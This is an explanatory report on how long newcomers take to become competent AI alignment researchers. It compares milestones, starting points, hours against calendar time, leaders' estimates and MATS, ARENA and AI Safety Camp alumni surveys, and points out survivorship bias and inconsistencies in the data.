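# How Long Newcomers Take to Become Competent Alignment Researchers

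## What counts as competence and how the time to reach it is measured

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. It is part of AI safety, a wider field that also covers dangers such as deliberate misuse, and most surveys and career guides use the wider name. Researchers work in AI companies, universities and independent nonprofits. The field is young, and 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, estimated in its guide *AI safety technical research* that only about 300 people worked on technical ways to reduce existential risks from AI in 2022. Many more people now want to do this work. About 2,200 applied for the summer 2026 round of MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for about three months, and MATS (2026) reports making about 120 offers.

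Published estimates of how long newcomers take to become competent alignment researchers range from a few months to many years. Much of this variation comes from people timing different things. No known study has followed newcomers along the whole path and recorded how long it took.

Most alignment research lies somewhere between the empirical and the theoretical. Empirical researchers experiment on existing AI models. They might train a model to have a hidden goal and see whether a given method can find it. Theoretical researchers reason about systems that may not exist yet, often by proving theorems or working out what properties a safe algorithm would need. Engineering supports the empirical side, and some of it requires little knowledge of machine learning. Charlie Rogers-Smith (2022), in *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, gives the example of tidying a codebase so that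 experiments run faster.

People in all these kinds of work either contribute to projects or lead them. A contributor carries out research that someone else has proposed, while a lead chooses the project and answers for its direction. Rogers-Smith adds that the two jobs never separate fully, since leads still have to execute and contributors still have to decide what to try next. The difference matters a great deal for timing. Most leads have a PhD, which takes four to six years by the estimate of 80,000 Hours, and contributors can do without one. (MATS sorts people by strength instead, into fast experimenters, conceptual thinkers, and managers with research knowledge, whom it calls Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers.)

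### Four milestones

Writers on the subject rarely define competence. They usually have one of four events in mind.

The earliest sign of competence is often a first useful result, meaning a finding that other researchers can build on, normally in a paper or a public write-up. Neel Nanda (2025) reports in *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* that MATS fellows who are totally new to this area, the study of what happens inside AI models, can often publish a paper at a top conference within a few months. But Nanda also says that research taste, the ability to choose promising questions without constant guidance, develops slowly, and suggests that beginners take a problem from a mentor to get around the lack of it. A first paper from a fellowship is therefore good evidence that a person can run experiments and write them up, but much weaker evidence that they could have chosen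 the question themselves.

A first paid research job is easier to date, because there is a contract, but its timing reflects the number of vacancies as well as the person's ability. 80,000 Hours has seen "exceptionally talented people" move into AI safety from other quantitative fields in less than a year, but warns others that they may need several years to build their skills first. Several of the 38 leaders of top organisations surveyed for 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) said that a short course or fellowship gives enough background in AI to someone who is talented or has one to three years of relevant experience. They were talking about getting hired in general and expressly excluded technical research, so "one to three years" is not an estimate of how long it takes to become an alignment researcher.

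Independent work is the ability to carry a project through without close supervision. In 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, MATS Research found that employers care about this ability because they are short of senior people to supervise. Interviewees said that a three-month fellowship project is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close guidance. Nobody can date this milestone exactly, and dating it from a publication record will tend to put it too early.

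The last milestone is setting a research agenda, a programme of questions that can occupy a researcher or a whole team for years. Rogers-Smith calls this "a high bar" and names Paul Christiano and Chris Olah as people who cleared it. 80,000 Hours regards practice at setting and carrying out an agenda as probably the main benefit of a PhD.

People do not always reach these points in the same order. A strong software engineer may get a job on a research team before producing any research results. Theoretical work has few contributor posts, so a newcomer may have to work independently, perhaps on a grant, before being offered a salaried one.

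### Where the clock starts

The measured time depends just as much on the starting point. One option is to count from the book, talk or conversation that first made someone take the subject seriously, but people have to recall that date from memory, and they may do very little work in the months that follow. The start of serious study is a better marker of effort, though people differ on what counts as serious. Entry to a programme has an exact recorded date, but it comes later than the other two.

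The two most optimistic-sounding figures start late and so leave out earlier training. Nanda allows at most one month for learning the basics, then two to four weeks of throwaway projects lasting one to five days each. The month assumes a reader who already knows basic Python and introductory machine learning. The MATS research phase lasted only ten weeks in 2024, but yams, Jones and colleagues explained in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024) that the programme prefers applicants who are "90 percent of the way there", because the skills to contribute meaningfully take years to develop in most cases. A fellow may therefore have spent years building those skills before the ten weeks began.

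In an invented example, Ana, a physics teacher, reads a book about the risks of AI in January 2021. In July 2022 she begins to study machine learning every week. She starts a three-month fellowship in January 2024, stays for a three-month extension, and publishes her first useful result in July 2024. After six months of applications, she starts a paid research job in January 2025. A year later she is running projects without close supervision but has not yet set her own research agenda.

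| Clock starts at | First useful result (July 2024) | First paid research job (January 2025) | Independent work (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First interest (January 2021) | 3.5 years | 4 years | 5 years |
| First serious study (July 2022) | 2 years | 2.5 years | 3.5 years |
| Entry to a programme (January 2024) | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |

The fellowship could truthfully advertise that Ana took six months. Ana might say two years, counting from her evening coursework to the paper's publication. Her mother would say four, counting from the book to the job.

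Official statistics on doctorates also show how much the starting point changes the measured time. People who received US doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2024 took a median of 8.2 years from the bachelor's degree, 7.0 from the start of graduate school and 5.6 from the start of the doctoral programme, according to *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate* from NCSES, the US government's statistical centre for science and engineering. Even the last figure depends on a rule: the count begins with the master's if the student took one in the same field at the same university. Alignment research has no agreed rules of this kind.

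### Calendar time and focused hours

All the durations in Ana's table are in calendar time, which includes every month that passed, however she spent it. Focused hours are the hours a person spends learning or doing research. Suppose Ana read for about five hours a month during her first year and a half (90 hours), then studied for ten hours a week over 78 weeks (780 hours), and then worked 40 hours a week through 26 weeks of fellowship (1,040 hours). Her first result took three and a half years of calendar time and 1,910 focused hours, the equivalent of about 48 full-time weeks. She spent the next six months applying for jobs, which brought the calendar total to four years and added almost no focused hours.

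Hiring can add calendar time like this. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a set of interviews with experienced professionals trying to enter the field, describes one candidate's eight-month, eight-stage application for a post managing a small team. The two work tests took eight hours in all, and even with several interviews and a work trial, the candidate can have spent only a small part of those months on the process.

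Some advice is already given in hours. Rogers-Smith quotes a rule of thumb from the AI company DeepMind, which in 2022 was probably interested in interviewing engineers who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in "a few hundred hours". Three hundred hours is seven and a half weeks of full-time work, or thirty weeks at ten hours a week. For conceptual research, the same guide suggests testing fit by spending about 50 hours reading about one topic and about 50 more trying to say something new about it. Both figures describe tests of whether someone is suited to the work, not how long it takes to become competent.

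Hours are better than months for comparing people with different circumstances, but they are still a rough measure, because an hour with good feedback may teach more than an hour alone. After starting to supervise, Nanda was surprised by how much difference a weekly check-in made. Someone deciding whether to leave a job also needs the calendar figure, because they have to pay rent while they wait too.

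The time itself has four main parts:

- technical learning, which covers programming, mathematics and machine learning;
- the literature, where newcomers spend search time discovering what exists and deciding what to read in a scattered body of work, and digestion time understanding it;
- supervised research, in which a newcomer does real projects under someone more experienced;
- waiting for programme places, funding and jobs.

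These four parts overlap. A fellow reads papers while experiments run, and an applicant can study while waiting for an answer, so adding up separate estimates for each part would count some months twice. Waiting differs from the other three because it can take a lot of calendar time but hardly any focused hours.

### Who is missing from the averages

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a path only by the people who completed it. The error is easy to make here because those people are the easiest to find. *How to become an AI safety researcher* draws its lessons from conversations with eleven people who were already AI safety researchers. The doctorate figures above have the same limit, since they come from what NCSES describes as a census of people who received the degree, which excludes students who dropped out, even in their sixth year.

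An average that counts only people who found research jobs can understate how long it takes to get one. Suppose ten people begin serious study at the same time and are surveyed three years later. Four have research jobs, which took them 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 years to get, an average of 1.75 years. Three are still applying and three have given up. Even if the three applicants all found work immediately, the average for the seven would rise to about 2.3 years, and it would rise further if they took longer. The three who gave up have no finishing time, so no average can include them. A fairer summary would be that four in ten had a research job within three years. Calculating that proportion requires a record of everyone who started, and such records are scarce for alignment research.

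There is some direct evidence of how many people are still trying to enter the field. In MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about 26 percent of applicants for summer 2026 said they had applied before. Mentors put 15.2 percent of returning applicants on their ranked lists, compared with 6.2 percent of first-timers. Reapplying may improve people's chances, although those whose prospects had improved were probably also the most likely to try again. Of the 567 returning applicants in the comparison, 481 did not make any mentor's list. A survey of fellows would have missed all 481 and the time they had already spent.

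Including recent starters causes a similar problem, even among people who get in. When MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, 40 and 33 percent of respondents in the two latest groups had published something since the programme, compared with 64 to 83 percent in the four groups before them. The groups have only ten to twenty people each, but the most likely explanation is that the latest fellows had less time to publish.

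*I'm leaving AI alignment* describes four years of trying to become an alignment researcher before leaving the field. Averages based only on successful careers exclude attempts like this.

### Three kinds of evidence

Organisation leaders see many candidates and know what they themselves require, so their estimates are the best guide to the standard newcomers must meet. Their estimates of how long people took to reach it are less reliable, because a leader usually meets an applicant near the end of the process and may have only a vague idea of when that person began. The published estimates also combine many opinions into one. For example, yams and colleagues conducted 31 anonymous interviews and present a "collective, distilled consensus", which hides how far the individual answers differed. MATS Research says its later round of interviews is "not a quantitative study".

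Surveys of programme alumni can show what share of respondents have published or found work, and sometimes how much a programme helped. In *MATS alumni impact analysis*, 10 percent of alumni said the fellowship had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14 percent said by one to six months. These figures estimate the time saved, not the total time taken. Respondents are also a selected group, because the programme chose them and they then chose to answer. For this reason, MATS treats its 2025 alumni survey as an upper bound on the programme's impact. Similarly, any time to competence estimated from such a group is probably too short for newcomers in general.

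Newcomers' own accounts are the only source that regularly records false starts, periods without funding and hours worked around another job. But each account covers one person, is told from memory, and uses a milestone the writer chose. *How to be an AI safety research engineer*, written by someone who found work in the field, gives "about a year" as the time to expect for upskilling and job hunting. The writer who left after four years had nine months of funding between January 2019 and January 2020. Both accounts can be accurate, but a newcomer can't tell from them which experience is more common.

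## How long organisation leaders say it takes

MATS has twice asked employers what kinds of researchers they need, and the time people take to become useful came up along the way. For the first round, in the winter and spring of 2024, yams and colleagues held 31 interviews of 30 minutes to two hours. They list senior researchers, organisation leaders, social scientists, strategists, funders and policy experts among the interviewees. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS and a co-author of the report, described the group more narrowly in a January 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. He said the team looked for every AI safety organisation that was hiring and talked to the most senior safety person it could reach there.

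On either description, the interviewers wanted to know what organisations needed, not how long people had taken to meet those needs. The durations they published are remarks about hiring and training, and nothing suggests that they calculated these from particular people's careers. Because they published only a merged consensus, readers can't tell whether a figure such as "six months or more" came from twenty interviewees, two interviewees, or MATS staff's own experience.

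### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

How long it takes depends a great deal on which of MATS's three types a researcher is, although yams and colleagues add that the differences fade with experience.

An organisation that hires an Iterator, or fast experimenter, from outside AI safety may have to allow six months or more for further learning, because the work requires deep knowledge of a particular area. This is in addition to the time spent gaining earlier experience, since almost all Iterators had already proved themselves in another field, often as fast-working engineers in companies or universities. A team with a long list of experiments to run can give some of them to an inexperienced Iterator, who improves by working through them. Some improve faster than others, and some never go on to lead a team.

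Connectors link theory with experiment and open new lines of work. One example is Buck Shlegeris, known for AI control, which looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if those systems are working against their users. Yams and colleagues say that Connectors often need a long time to produce anything important, but don't say how long. A Connector has to absorb several rival ways of thinking about the problem and then argue about them with people in the field, who have little time to spare. Yams and colleagues think people learn to reason well about AI safety mainly by doing a great deal of it, and they consider it nearly impossible to hire a ready-made Connector from elsewhere.

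In The Cognitive Revolution interview, Kidd said that Shlegeris and Evan Hubinger, another well-known Connector, had no PhDs but spent years at MIRI, an older AI safety research institute, before producing the ideas they are known for. Most other prominent Connectors spent a long time in research PhDs. These are famous successes, so their histories can't show how long a typical attempt lasts or how often attempts fail. Aspiring Connectors also have few results to show along the way, so it is hard for anyone, including themselves, to tell whether they are progressing slowly or not at all.

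Amplifiers, who mainly manage and support other researchers, often find jobs with little previous exposure to AI safety. This is the shortest of the three times, but it doesn't count the years they usually spent building management skills in other jobs. The supply of amplifiers has not met demand. Kidd compared the search for a good people manager who also has research experience to "trying to hit two bullseyes". On another podcast, Into AI Safety, Kidd said that most of MATS's own research managers had come from academic research, data science, consulting or technology startups.

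### How "years" and "relatively quickly" can both be true

According to yams and colleagues, in most cases "it takes years" to build the necessary skills. This seems to conflict with another passage in the same report, where they write that a technically accomplished person who cares about AI safety can become an "arguably useful researcher relatively quickly" if MATS or a similar programme supplies a problem to work on and supportive peers.

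The estimates differ mainly because the longer one includes the time it takes to acquire the skills, while the shorter one starts with a person who already has most of them. The milestones also differ. An "arguably useful" researcher has met a lower standard than someone who contributes meaningfully, and has had somebody else choose the problem. "Relatively" is a comparison with Connectors, whose training yams and colleagues describe as slow and expensive, so it could easily mean a year.

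Suppose Ben has worked for four years as a machine learning engineer. He spends six months learning about alignment and then ten weeks in a fellowship, where he takes a problem from his mentor and gets a result that another team uses. He reached that result a little over eight months after turning to alignment, or about four years and eight months after starting as an engineer. Neither figure includes his degree. If his next employer expects him to choose the problem himself, he may still be years from meeting that standard.

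MATS deliberately selects people like Ben. It prefers applicants who are "90 percent of the way there" because, in its experience, this works more reliably than training even a very fast learner from nothing. The 90 percent is a figure of speech and too loose to plan a career around. Taken literally, with the ten-week research phase of 2024 supplying the last tenth, it would put the whole path at 100 weeks of full-time work, or roughly two years.

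Kidd explained in an online comment that producing a researcher "takes a long time (with a high drop-out rate)" and often requires an apprenticeship with one of a small number of mentors, so MATS prefers to speed up people who are already on their way. On Into AI Safety, Kidd said more bluntly that MATS picks the best people rather than those it could improve most, and that selection has more effect than training. Kidd gave no figure for the drop-out rate, which matters because estimates of how long it takes to become a researcher describe only the people who finish.

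The fellows' backgrounds give a rough idea of how much time they have already put in. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the median fellow is 27, about five years past the usual age for finishing a first degree. About 15 percent have PhDs. Another 20 percent have no bachelor's degree, and Kidd described them as exceptionally good engineers. He said fellows who arrive with research experience do much better on average, but did not say how MATS measures the difference.

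### Leaders who give figures

Few leaders have given an estimate under their own names. Adam Gleave, who runs the nonprofit research institute FAR.AI, did so with Ortega and McGowan in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*. They estimate that it typically takes around five years to gain the skills and experience of a research lead. The slow part is learning to judge which research ideas are worth pursuing. Testing an idea by experiment can easily take six months, so a person who learned only from finished experiments would get feedback on about ten ideas in five years. An experienced mentor can often say within a week whether an idea is promising.

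The five years are for people who want their own research direction. Gleave and colleagues recommend that someone who wants to carry out experiments well work as an engineer on a strong team instead, since people learn to execute faster there than in a PhD. They add that five years of preparation makes little sense for anyone who expects AI to transform society within five years. Someone who expects this in ten years would have about five years left to lead research after preparing.

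The estimate is mainly Gleave's own opinion, and Gleave enjoyed doing a PhD. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, has no PhD and thinks that trying to get one would have led to a far less successful career. Their own histories probably influenced their advice. Nanda's figures in *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* are for much earlier milestones. Nanda says the preparation it recommends is often sufficient for a university lab but not for most AI companies, where researchers share a large codebase with hundreds of colleagues and need engineering skills that take much longer to gain.

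| Whose estimate | Starting point | Milestone | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| yams and colleagues | Before most of the skills are in place | Meaningful contribution | Years, in most cases |
| yams and colleagues | Technical record in another field | Ready to work as an Iterator | Six months or more |
| Nanda | New to interpretability, but selected and mentored by MATS | Paper at a top conference | Often a few months |
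| Gleave and colleagues | Early research career | Research lead | Around five years |

The estimates hardly conflict when read this way, because someone could publish after a few months of mentoring and still need most of Gleave's five years to become a lead. None of the estimates includes a range, though. An average of five years might mean that nearly everyone takes four to six, or that some take two and others ten, and a newcomer would plan very differently in each case.

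### Why a useful researcher may still not get hired

By late 2025, many employers wanted researchers who were more than arguably useful. John Teichman alone conducted and wrote up the 23 interviews in the second round for MATS. The interviewees worked at AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks, funders and government bodies, mostly on the technical side. A shortage of supervisors limits how many newcomers organisations can take on. One senior researcher can look after only a few juniors before supervision gets worse, so an organisation may have the money for a junior post but nobody to manage the person in it.

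Such organisations look for people who need very little supervision, typically experienced researchers who can set an agenda and contribute straight away. Researchers reach that stage much later than their first useful result. This is awkward for newcomers, because a job on a research team is one of the main places where people learn to work independently.

Fellowships help because a mentor can watch someone work and then recommend them. Employers told Teichman that they trust this kind of first-hand evidence more than degrees, interviews or even publications. But they disagreed about how to deal with the limits of a three-month project. Some wanted to observe people for longer, while others suggested four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four to five times as many candidates. Employers' estimates of how long it takes to become an independent researcher deserve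 some caution, since they disagree about how long it takes to recognise one.

In The Cognitive Revolution interview, Kidd said that many people do a moderate amount of retraining and then can't get hired. Hiring managers report that they have money and a clear need, but applicants don't meet their standard. Fast-growing teams want people who could soon manage others, and Kidd had heard of one manager at the AI company Anthropic with 18 direct reports. It is hard for a team like that to take on a recruit who needs close attention, even one who does good work.

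The standard for getting hired also depends on who else is applying. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of published writing on hiring in the field, between 2,000 and 2,500 people will complete technical research fellowships in 2026. With so many to choose from, employers can ask for more experience, so newcomers could take longer to get hired even if they become competent just as quickly.

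Some rejected applicants may already be competent. The same review notes that even the best ways of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately well, and argues that fellowships probably lose promising people more or less at random. Kidd, by contrast, told Into AI Safety that MATS rarely rejects people who are really good. That is difficult to check, because a programme sees far more of the people it admits than of those it turns away. Employers, too, can watch their recruits develop for years but may never learn that a rejected applicant was doing good research elsewhere a few months later.

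### Two more encouraging reports

80,000 Hours was more optimistic after its 2025 survey of 38 people running AI safety organisations, concluding that newcomers "don't need 10+ years or a niche skill set" to contribute. This was the writer's overall impression from the responses, and the survey covered many kinds of work. The leaders' figure of one to three years' experience also covered policy work but not technical research. When 80,000 Hours asked who was hardest to find, the answers that stood out were chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI.

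This offers aspiring alignment researchers only a little comfort, because "less than ten years" is consistent with Gleave's five years for research leads and with the "years" that yams and colleagues give. The figure mainly corrects the idea that AI safety organisations only want people with very long careers.

BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports interviews with hiring managers in research, policy and communications. BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, found that the managers most wanted people who could "hit the ground running" and lead work without much help. They didn't require years of experience in AI safety, partly because few people have as many as five. They would accept a strong record in another field, from either a long career or a few impressive projects, if the person also cared about the risks from AI.

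This is more encouraging for established experts than for recent graduates. BlueDot's example of a research lead is a recognised, published expert who can take a study from the first question to the final paper. Someone like that may only need to learn about AI safety and could be ready in months, but a recent graduate would have to build that record first. BlueDot says the biggest barrier for capable people is a lack of context, and recommends its own free 30-hour course to address it. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but it may be right about experienced professionals. The course could teach a senior engineer why the field exists and what its organisations do, but it could not give a beginner the engineering experience.

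BlueDot's interviews provide separate support for MATS's finding that employers want independence. But the published evidence comes from a small group of people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* warns that it relies heavily on Kidd and MATS and may have inherited their biases. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, which lists research managers and mid-career professionals among the people the field lacks, is also largely an account of a conversation with Kidd. 80,000 Hours adds that other leaders say similar things, but articles that repeat one well-placed person's view should not be counted as separate surveys.

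### Will AI tools make the path longer?

Employers in MATS's second round expected AI to raise the standard for junior researchers. Some teams at leading AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and teams were moving towards AI agents that build whole features of a program on their own. Senior engineers got more out of these tools because they could spot bad designs and tell the AI what to fix, while juniors often accepted messy code that someone then had to rewrite. The employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. Most of the technical organisations also thought Connectors would become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily experiments.

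If they are right, the fastest way into the field will become less useful. An Iterator who can run experiments on someone else's question would be competing with software, and newcomers would need better research taste to get hired. Since taste develops slowly, getting a first job would probably take longer.

The same tools can also help people learn and produce results sooner. Nanda found the fellows of early 2025 strikingly better than those of about six months before, and thinks better AI models explain a good part of the improvement. Kidd expects AI to reduce the minimum technical skill needed to contribute, and told The Cognitive Revolution that young people may have an advantage because they have used the newest tools constantly. This is compatible with the employers' view, because a newcomer with good AI tools could reach a first result sooner than before but then wait longer for a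 job, as first results would impress employers less.

It is hard to say how much weight to put on these forecasts. The people yams and colleagues interviewed in 2024 disagreed about future needs, and few organisations wanted to hire Connectors. Less than two years later, most of the technical organisations in the second round expected Connectors to become more valuable, while Kidd thought Amplifiers would probably be the most sought-after type within a year or two. Asked by a reader how well the 2024 findings had held up, MATS said it had not explicitly assessed them, though its impression was that the three types still made sense. Employers can describe their current requirements with some authority, but a newcomer who needs three years to meet them has to guess what those employers will want by then.

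## What surveys of programme alumni show

Several training programmes have asked their alumni what they went on to do. The answers are firmer evidence than leaders' impressions because they count particular people with jobs and papers. But they are less useful for estimating how long people take to become competent. Each survey records what people were doing on a certain date, which may be the last day of a course or two years after a fellowship, and hardly any record when those people started out.

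### The MATS survey of 2024

The fullest survey is *MATS alumni impact analysis*, in which 72 people from the first four MATS cohorts answered questions in early and mid-2024 about their careers since the programme. Those cohorts ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023, so some respondents had left about two years earlier and others less than a year earlier. Because MATS combines their answers, the results don't show whether people from the earlier cohorts had progressed further in their careers.

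Forty percent of respondents had a bachelor's as their highest degree, 40 percent a master's and 20 percent a PhD. Forty-nine percent said they were currently working or interning on alignment or AI control, and another 29 percent were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78 percent in alignment research.

"Independently" here means outside an organisation, not that the person was good enough to work without supervision. The survey doesn't show how many of these alumni had an income from their research. Individual answers show that some alumni were still unsettled. One was doing a project at AI Safety Camp, a programme largely for newcomers. Another had spent years applying for any AI safety post that fitted their constraints, and had found short-term grants too stressful to live on.

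Since MATS, 54 percent of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64 percent accepted an offer. MATS doesn't say how many gave details, but even if all of them did, only about 25 people accepted offers, or a third of respondents. About 35 said they were working or interning on alignment, so at least ten must have found this work some other way, perhaps by returning to a PhD or starting an organisation. The published results don't include offer dates, so it's unclear how long alumni took to get a first job.

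The survey also found that 68 percent had published alignment research during or since the programme. The most common kind of publication, at 45 percent, was a post on LessWrong, a forum without peer review where much AI safety research first appears. Only some of these posts will have been useful to other researchers, so 68 percent is a generous estimate of how many had reached a first useful result.

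MATS also asked what difference it had made to these publications. Ten percent said it had saved them more than six months, 14 percent said one to six months, and 78 percent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. These are probably percentages of the roughly 49 respondents who had published, not of all 72, because only 68 percent of all respondents had a publication. If so, about five people saved more than six months and about seven saved one to six.

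All the alumni surveyed were guessing how their lives would have gone without the programme, which is hard to estimate to the nearest six months. Most of those who published doubted they would have written the paper otherwise, so the question of how much time the programme saved them hardly applies.

With so few respondents, a handful of people can noticeably change a result. MATS first reported that 7 percent of respondents, or five people, were working on AI capabilities (research to make AI systems more powerful). It later corrected this to 1.4 percent, or one person, because two of the five had not completed the programme in the period the survey covered and two had answered after data collection closed.

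### What the missing answers could change

If the 72 respondents were 46 percent of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni, and about 85 did not answer. About 56 respondents were in alignment research. What the 85 were doing is unknown, so the true share of alumni in alignment research could be anywhere from 36 percent (56 of 157), if none of the 85 were, to 90 percent (141 of 157), if all of them were.

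| Outcome | Respondents | Lowest possible share of all alumni | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In alignment research, including independently | 56 of 72 (78%) | 36% | 90% |
| Working or interning on alignment or control | 35 of 72 (49%) | 22% | 76% |
| Published alignment research | 49 of 72 (68%) | 31% | 85% |

Both ends of each range are very unlikely. A more plausible pessimistic case is that people who didn't answer were half as likely to be in alignment research as those who did. In that case, about 33 of the 85 who didn't answer, and 57 percent of all alumni, would be in alignment research. The true figure is probably below 78 percent, because someone who has left the field has little reason to fill in a form about their alignment career, although people with demanding research jobs also ignore surveys.

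The ranges also depend on respondents describing their work accurately and all meaning the same thing by "alignment research", which even a 100% response rate would not guarantee.

### Five months after the extension

MATS has figures for a smaller group, with more precise dates. From 1 April to 25 July 2024, 36 scholars (now called fellows) continued their projects from the ten-week main programme in an extension. In December, about five months after the extension ended, 18 of them answered a survey or gave an interview.

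Eleven of the 18 (61 percent) were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some safety-related work, and three had no paid position. This was about eleven months after they entered MATS (ten weeks, nearly four months and another five months). No other programme discussed here reports both an employment figure and the time elapsed.

Six of the 18 were doing independent research and four were taking PhDs, so full-time work on AI safety often wasn't an ordinary job. MATS gives two figures for how many had joined organisations: 6 percent at technical safety organisations in its opening summary, and about 17 percent at "established orgs" further down. The second figure, which is about three people, fits the total of 18 when added to the six independent researchers, four PhD students, one person building skills in industry, one founder and three people without work. On that reading, at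 most four were at an AI safety organisation, including the founder.

Many had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of someone who planned to do so and succeeded. One person joined such a company in a technical role outside safety. Mentors had been more hopeful about scholars in the winter programme that came before the extension. According to MATS, they judged that 41 percent of the 56 scholars they evaluated could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team, and that 77 percent could write a first-author paper for a top conference. The two groups overlap but are not identical, and 18 people is a small sample, but the gap is large. Mentors may have been too generous, or capable scholars may have found too few vacancies. Both may be true, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

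About 75 percent of the extension scholars published their work as a paper, a blog post or code. MATS says in one place that 57 percent of those who published had a paper accepted at a conference, which would be about 43 percent of all extension scholars, and in another that 57 percent of all extension scholars published a peer-reviewed paper. Either way, the extra time seems to have mattered, because scholars generally felt after the main programme that their research had only just gained momentum and was far from ready to publish. Extension scholars took something like six months to go from entry to a first paper, although the fellowship lasted ten weeks.

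Half the group didn't answer the December follow-up, so the possible ranges are wide here too. Between 31 and 81 percent were working full-time on AI safety, and between 8 and 58 percent had no paid work.

The date of a survey matters as much as the response rate. Ana, the hypothetical physics teacher, finished her fellowship and extension in July 2024 and started a research job in January 2025. A survey in December 2024 would have recorded her as unemployed, but one a few weeks later would have recorded that she had a research job.

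Extensions have since become longer and more common. MATS said before its summer 2026 programme that about 75 percent of fellows continue for another six to twelve months. Pivotal, a nine-week research fellowship in London, offers extensions of up to six months, and its *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* reports that about 70 percent of recent fellows continued. A MATS fellow who takes the full extension after a twelve-week programme spends about fifteen months there. This makes cohorts harder to compare, because one year after entry a fellow used to be several months into a job search but may now still be a funded fellow.

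### MATS's newest figures

MATS's advertised success rate has changed a little, and so has the group it describes. In a 2025 call for applications to its ninth cohort, MATS said that 80 percent of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. The announcement for summer 2026 gave the figure as about 80 percent of "alumni", with no cut-off date. By about September 2026, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, the programme's main web page, gave 75 percent and listed 631 participants since late 2021.

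This doesn't show that graduates have become less successful. The 2025 figure left out recent graduates, so the people it counted had had more time to find work. MATS has also grown quickly, so recent graduates now make up a large part of the total. None of the three announcements explains how MATS counted or what it did about people it couldn't trace.

The figures may still be more complete than the 2024 survey. In a comment on that survey, MATS said it was separately looking up where each alumnus had ended up, which was usually public. If the 80 percent came from that work, missing answers would be much less of a problem. It would also suggest that missing answers hadn't inflated the 2024 results. For 80 percent of the original 157 alumni to be in the field, about 70 of the 85 who didn't answer would have to be in it, a slightly higher share than among those who did. But the 80 percent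 could also reflect a broader definition, since "AI safety or security" includes policy and security work that respondents in 2024 may not have counted as alignment research.

For a newcomer, the main limitation is that a figure of 75 or 80 percent "now working" in a field doesn't show when those alumni started. Someone who found a job within a month counts the same as someone who needed two years and a second fellowship.

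### An unsigned analysis of the 2025 survey

MATS's 2025 alumni survey received 123 responses. The results appear on a website with no named author or publisher. Whoever wrote it had access to MATS's application records, mentor evaluations and internal reviews from five cohorts, and recommends changes to the programme's autumn 2026 admissions, so they almost certainly worked for MATS or had its permission. The site is an internal working analysis generated in May 2026. MATS has not published it under its own name, although it did so with the 2024 survey.

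The written summary and the table above it disagree about how many respondents worked at an AI safety organisation. The summary gives 50 to 80 percent or more, depending on the cohort, while the table gives 83 to 100 percent. The table also lists 50 to 100 percent of each cohort as working at a leading AI company. In the most recent cohort, that includes all 18 people, 94 percent of whom are also listed at an AI safety organisation. A safety researcher at Anthropic could reasonably tick both boxes, but it is hard to believe that all 18 had jobs like that, especially when nobody in the 2024 follow-up had clearly got one. A mistake in processing the answers seems more likely.

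The timing could explain part of it. The eighth cohort took place in summer 2025, so its members answered the survey during the fellowship or just afterwards. Some may have named MATS, or their mentor's organisation, as their employer.

The summary and the table also differ on what helped alumni most. According to the summary, connections and a stronger résumé "dominate the list" and people named skills less often. In the table, better research or technical skills come first with 32 mentions, ahead of a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). Combining the last three would support the summary, but that compares three items with one. The 2024 survey is consistent with the table, as 49 percent said MATS had improved their skills in ways that helped them get through hiring rounds, while 38 percent said it had given them evidence employers could easily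 recognise.

The employment figures from 2025 are not reliable enough to use until they are corrected. The publication figures are more believable because they rise with time since the programme, as expected. The sixth cohort began in summer 2024, a little over a year before the survey. Of its 23 self-selected respondents, including those who took the extension, about 17 had published something since MATS and about 10, or roughly two in five, had a paper at a top conference.

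### Other programmes

ARENA is a five-week course in London that teaches machine learning skills for AI safety. It surveys everyone who completes the course, so no answers are missing, but it does so on the last day. When the May–June 2026 course ended, 6 of the 26 participants had full-time AI safety jobs starting within four months, all secured before the course began. Six others were in hiring processes, two of them as a direct result of attending. Eight were applying, five planned to apply later, and one intended to work in a neighbouring field.

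Earlier courses had similar results. ARENA reports that at the end of its January–February 2026 course, 4 of 29 participants were in hiring processes and 24 were applying or planning to apply. At the end of the course before that, four people had offers and 23 were applying or planning to apply, though ARENA notes that some of the offers were to continue work they were already doing. These surveys show where people stand when technical training ends, when most still have their job search ahead of them. A follow-up a year later would give much better evidence of how long it takes.

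The study with the best method assessed AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into project teams with a research mentor for a few weeks. The camp's organisers commissioned it from Arb Research, two of whose directors are camp alumni. Holton and Yagudin looked up the careers of 101 people from three past camps instead of relying only on those who replied to a survey. They found that 21 people with no earlier publications on AI or AI safety had published some after the camp, not counting their camp project or its follow-ups. Eight of the 21 had no previous research experience in AI or related fields and had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

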